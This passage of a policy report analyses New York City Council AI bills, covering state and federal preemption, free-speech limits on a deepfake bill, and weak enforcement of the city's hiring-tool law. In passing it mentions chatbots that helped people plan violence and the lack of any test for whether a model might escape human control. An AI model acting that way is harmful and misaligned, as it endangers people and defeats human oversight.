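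The business groups' arguments are slight evidence that no such clause exists. Tomkowitz asked the Council to consider whether the RAISE Act made the Council's bills unnecessary, and Chowdhury complained about accumulating layers of regulation. Neither argued that the state had forbidden the bills, which would have been a much stronger objection.

Without an express ban, the city would have a decent case. In 2025, in *Glen Oaks Village Owners v. City of New York*, the state's highest court ruled that New York's climate law had not displaced a city law limiting emissions from large buildings, because the state had set broad goals and left room for the city to do more. A judge could treat a city AI law the same way. A company could respond that the RAISE Act looks more like a complete system, since it sets detailed duties for a few developers and has a state office supervise them.

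The state legislature could also settle the question. A Senate bill would add third-party verification for AI developers' safety and transparency duties, according to FastDemocracy's *S 10373* (2026), but it has been in committee since May. If it passed, 2602 might become redundant for the largest models or conflict with the state law.

#### Washington

Congress has not banned local AI rules. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a bill. President Trump later set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The task force sued Colorado first, and the state greatly weakened its law five weeks later, as Gioino recounted.

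To overturn a city law, the task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution, for example because it interferes too much with trade between states. But the Colorado case suggests that a lawsuit can achieve its aim without a final ruling. New York City might hold out longer, because it has more lawyers than most cities and a Speaker who wants the fight. A new act of Congress would be a greater danger to the bills, because a clear federal ban would override them however well the Council had drafted them.

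#### Free speech

Intro 504 is the easiest of these bills to challenge under the First Amendment. The official has to show only that he or she objected to such images in advance, not that an image is sexual, false or harmful. The public summary mentions no exception for satire. A mayor could therefore stop New Yorkers from using Grok to make satirical images of him, such as one showing him asleep at his desk, and a company that let them do it could face a criminal charge.

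Judges protect jokes about politicians more firmly than almost any other speech. In 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law on election deepfakes after Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video of Kamala Harris, sued the state. X, which is now part of the same company as Grok, has sued California and Minnesota over laws of this kind and would probably sue New York City over a similar one.

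Many people now make pictures with the kind of tool the bill restricts. That weakens the argument supporters could make that the bill doesn't restrict opinion because anyone could still draw the mayor asleep at his desk. The Council would do better to limit the bill to sexual images and to fakes that could fool a reasonable viewer, and to protect everyone, not only politicians. Tomkowitz also supports action against harmful, deceptive deepfakes, if the Council tailors the rules to actual harm.

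Labeling requirements are easier to defend than bans. State election law already requires campaigns to disclose deceptive AI content in political ads. Menin's Intro 12-A would also make them send data on where AI content came from to the city's Campaign Finance Board, according to Citizens Union's *Testimony June 22, 2026* (2026). Even this bill overlaps with state law. In *Testimony on NYC Council Bills Regulating AI and Prediction Markets*, Camarda (2026) told a committee that Reinvent Albany, a watchdog group, supported the bill's aims but wanted the Council to account better for existing law. A state bill much like Intro 504, which would make owners of AI generators prevent unauthorized realistic depictions of public officials and candidates, is in committee in Albany, according to BillTrack50's *NY A00235* (2025). The state may therefore decide for the city whether to impose that requirement.

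### Should the Council deal with present harms first?

The privacy group EPIC and Jumaane Williams, the NYC Public Advocate, both testified on October 5 in favor of action on present harms. Williams cited chatbots that helped people plan violence, preventable suicides, sexual images of women and girls, and scams that copy a victim's face or voice. He called much of the Council's package "common-sense".

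EPIC has supported a state bill that would make companies tell people before using AI in decisions about housing, jobs and health care, and let them opt out or appeal. The bill would also require regular independent audits and let people sue. A rule like this would require less of city officials than 2602 does. An auditor can count how many Black and white applicants a hiring tool rejects, but there is no accepted test for whether a model will one day escape human control.

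The Council already has bills of this kind. Williams's Intro 708 would require companies to get residents' consent before using their personal information to train AI, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 708* (2026). The bill has been in committee since February.

The Council faces the least legal risk when it regulates the city's own use of AI. The GUARD Act, a package it passed in November 2025, requires a city office to publish a list of the AI systems it has assessed before agencies deploy them, according to the Council's announcement. The city can also set conditions for companies that want its contracts. This would affect SpaceXAI only if it wanted to sell Grok to city agencies.

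The Council could address present harms without delaying work on catastrophic ones. But the city has limited staff to enforce rules on either, and its record with an earlier AI law is poor.

### Local Law 144

In 2021 the Council passed Local Law 144, which regulates software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes it as the first law of its kind in the country. An employer that uses such a tool must get an independent audit for racial and gender bias every year, publish a summary, and notify applicants. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the successor to the agency Menin once ran, began enforcing the law in July 2023.

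Enforcement has gone badly. In a 2025 audit, the state comptroller's office found that the department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

The department relied mainly on complaints, and few applicants know that software rejected them. The city's definition made this worse because it covers only tools that largely replace or outweigh human judgment. An employer can say a recruiter makes the final decision, skip the audit, and never tell applicants about the tool.

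Menin's package avoids some of these weaknesses. Bill 2602 defines AI very broadly, so companies would find it harder to argue that the law doesn't apply to them, but businesses dislike this breadth more than anything else in the bill. A $25,000 penalty is harder to ignore than a $500 one. The whistleblower reward could help most, because an employee who configured a hiring tool knows things about it that a rejected applicant has no way to learn.

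But 2602 would be harder to enforce than Local Law 144, which the city struggled to enforce. An inspector enforcing Local Law 144 mostly has to check whether an employer has posted an audit. Under 2602, someone would have to decide whether a validator had properly tested a model whose capabilities its own developers don't fully understand. The city would need specialists, and AI companies pay them far more than city agencies do.

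Council Member Julie Won's Intro 919 would address part of this by creating an office of AI oversight in the department. The office would take complaints, run an online portal and recommend enforcement, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026). Harmalkar's *CM Won Introduces AI Oversight Bill* reports that the comptroller's audit prompted the bill and that New York could be the first American city with such an office. The office would look at AI used in housing, credit and city services as well as in hiring, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026). Won introduced the bill in May, four months before Menin unveiled her package, and it is still in committee.
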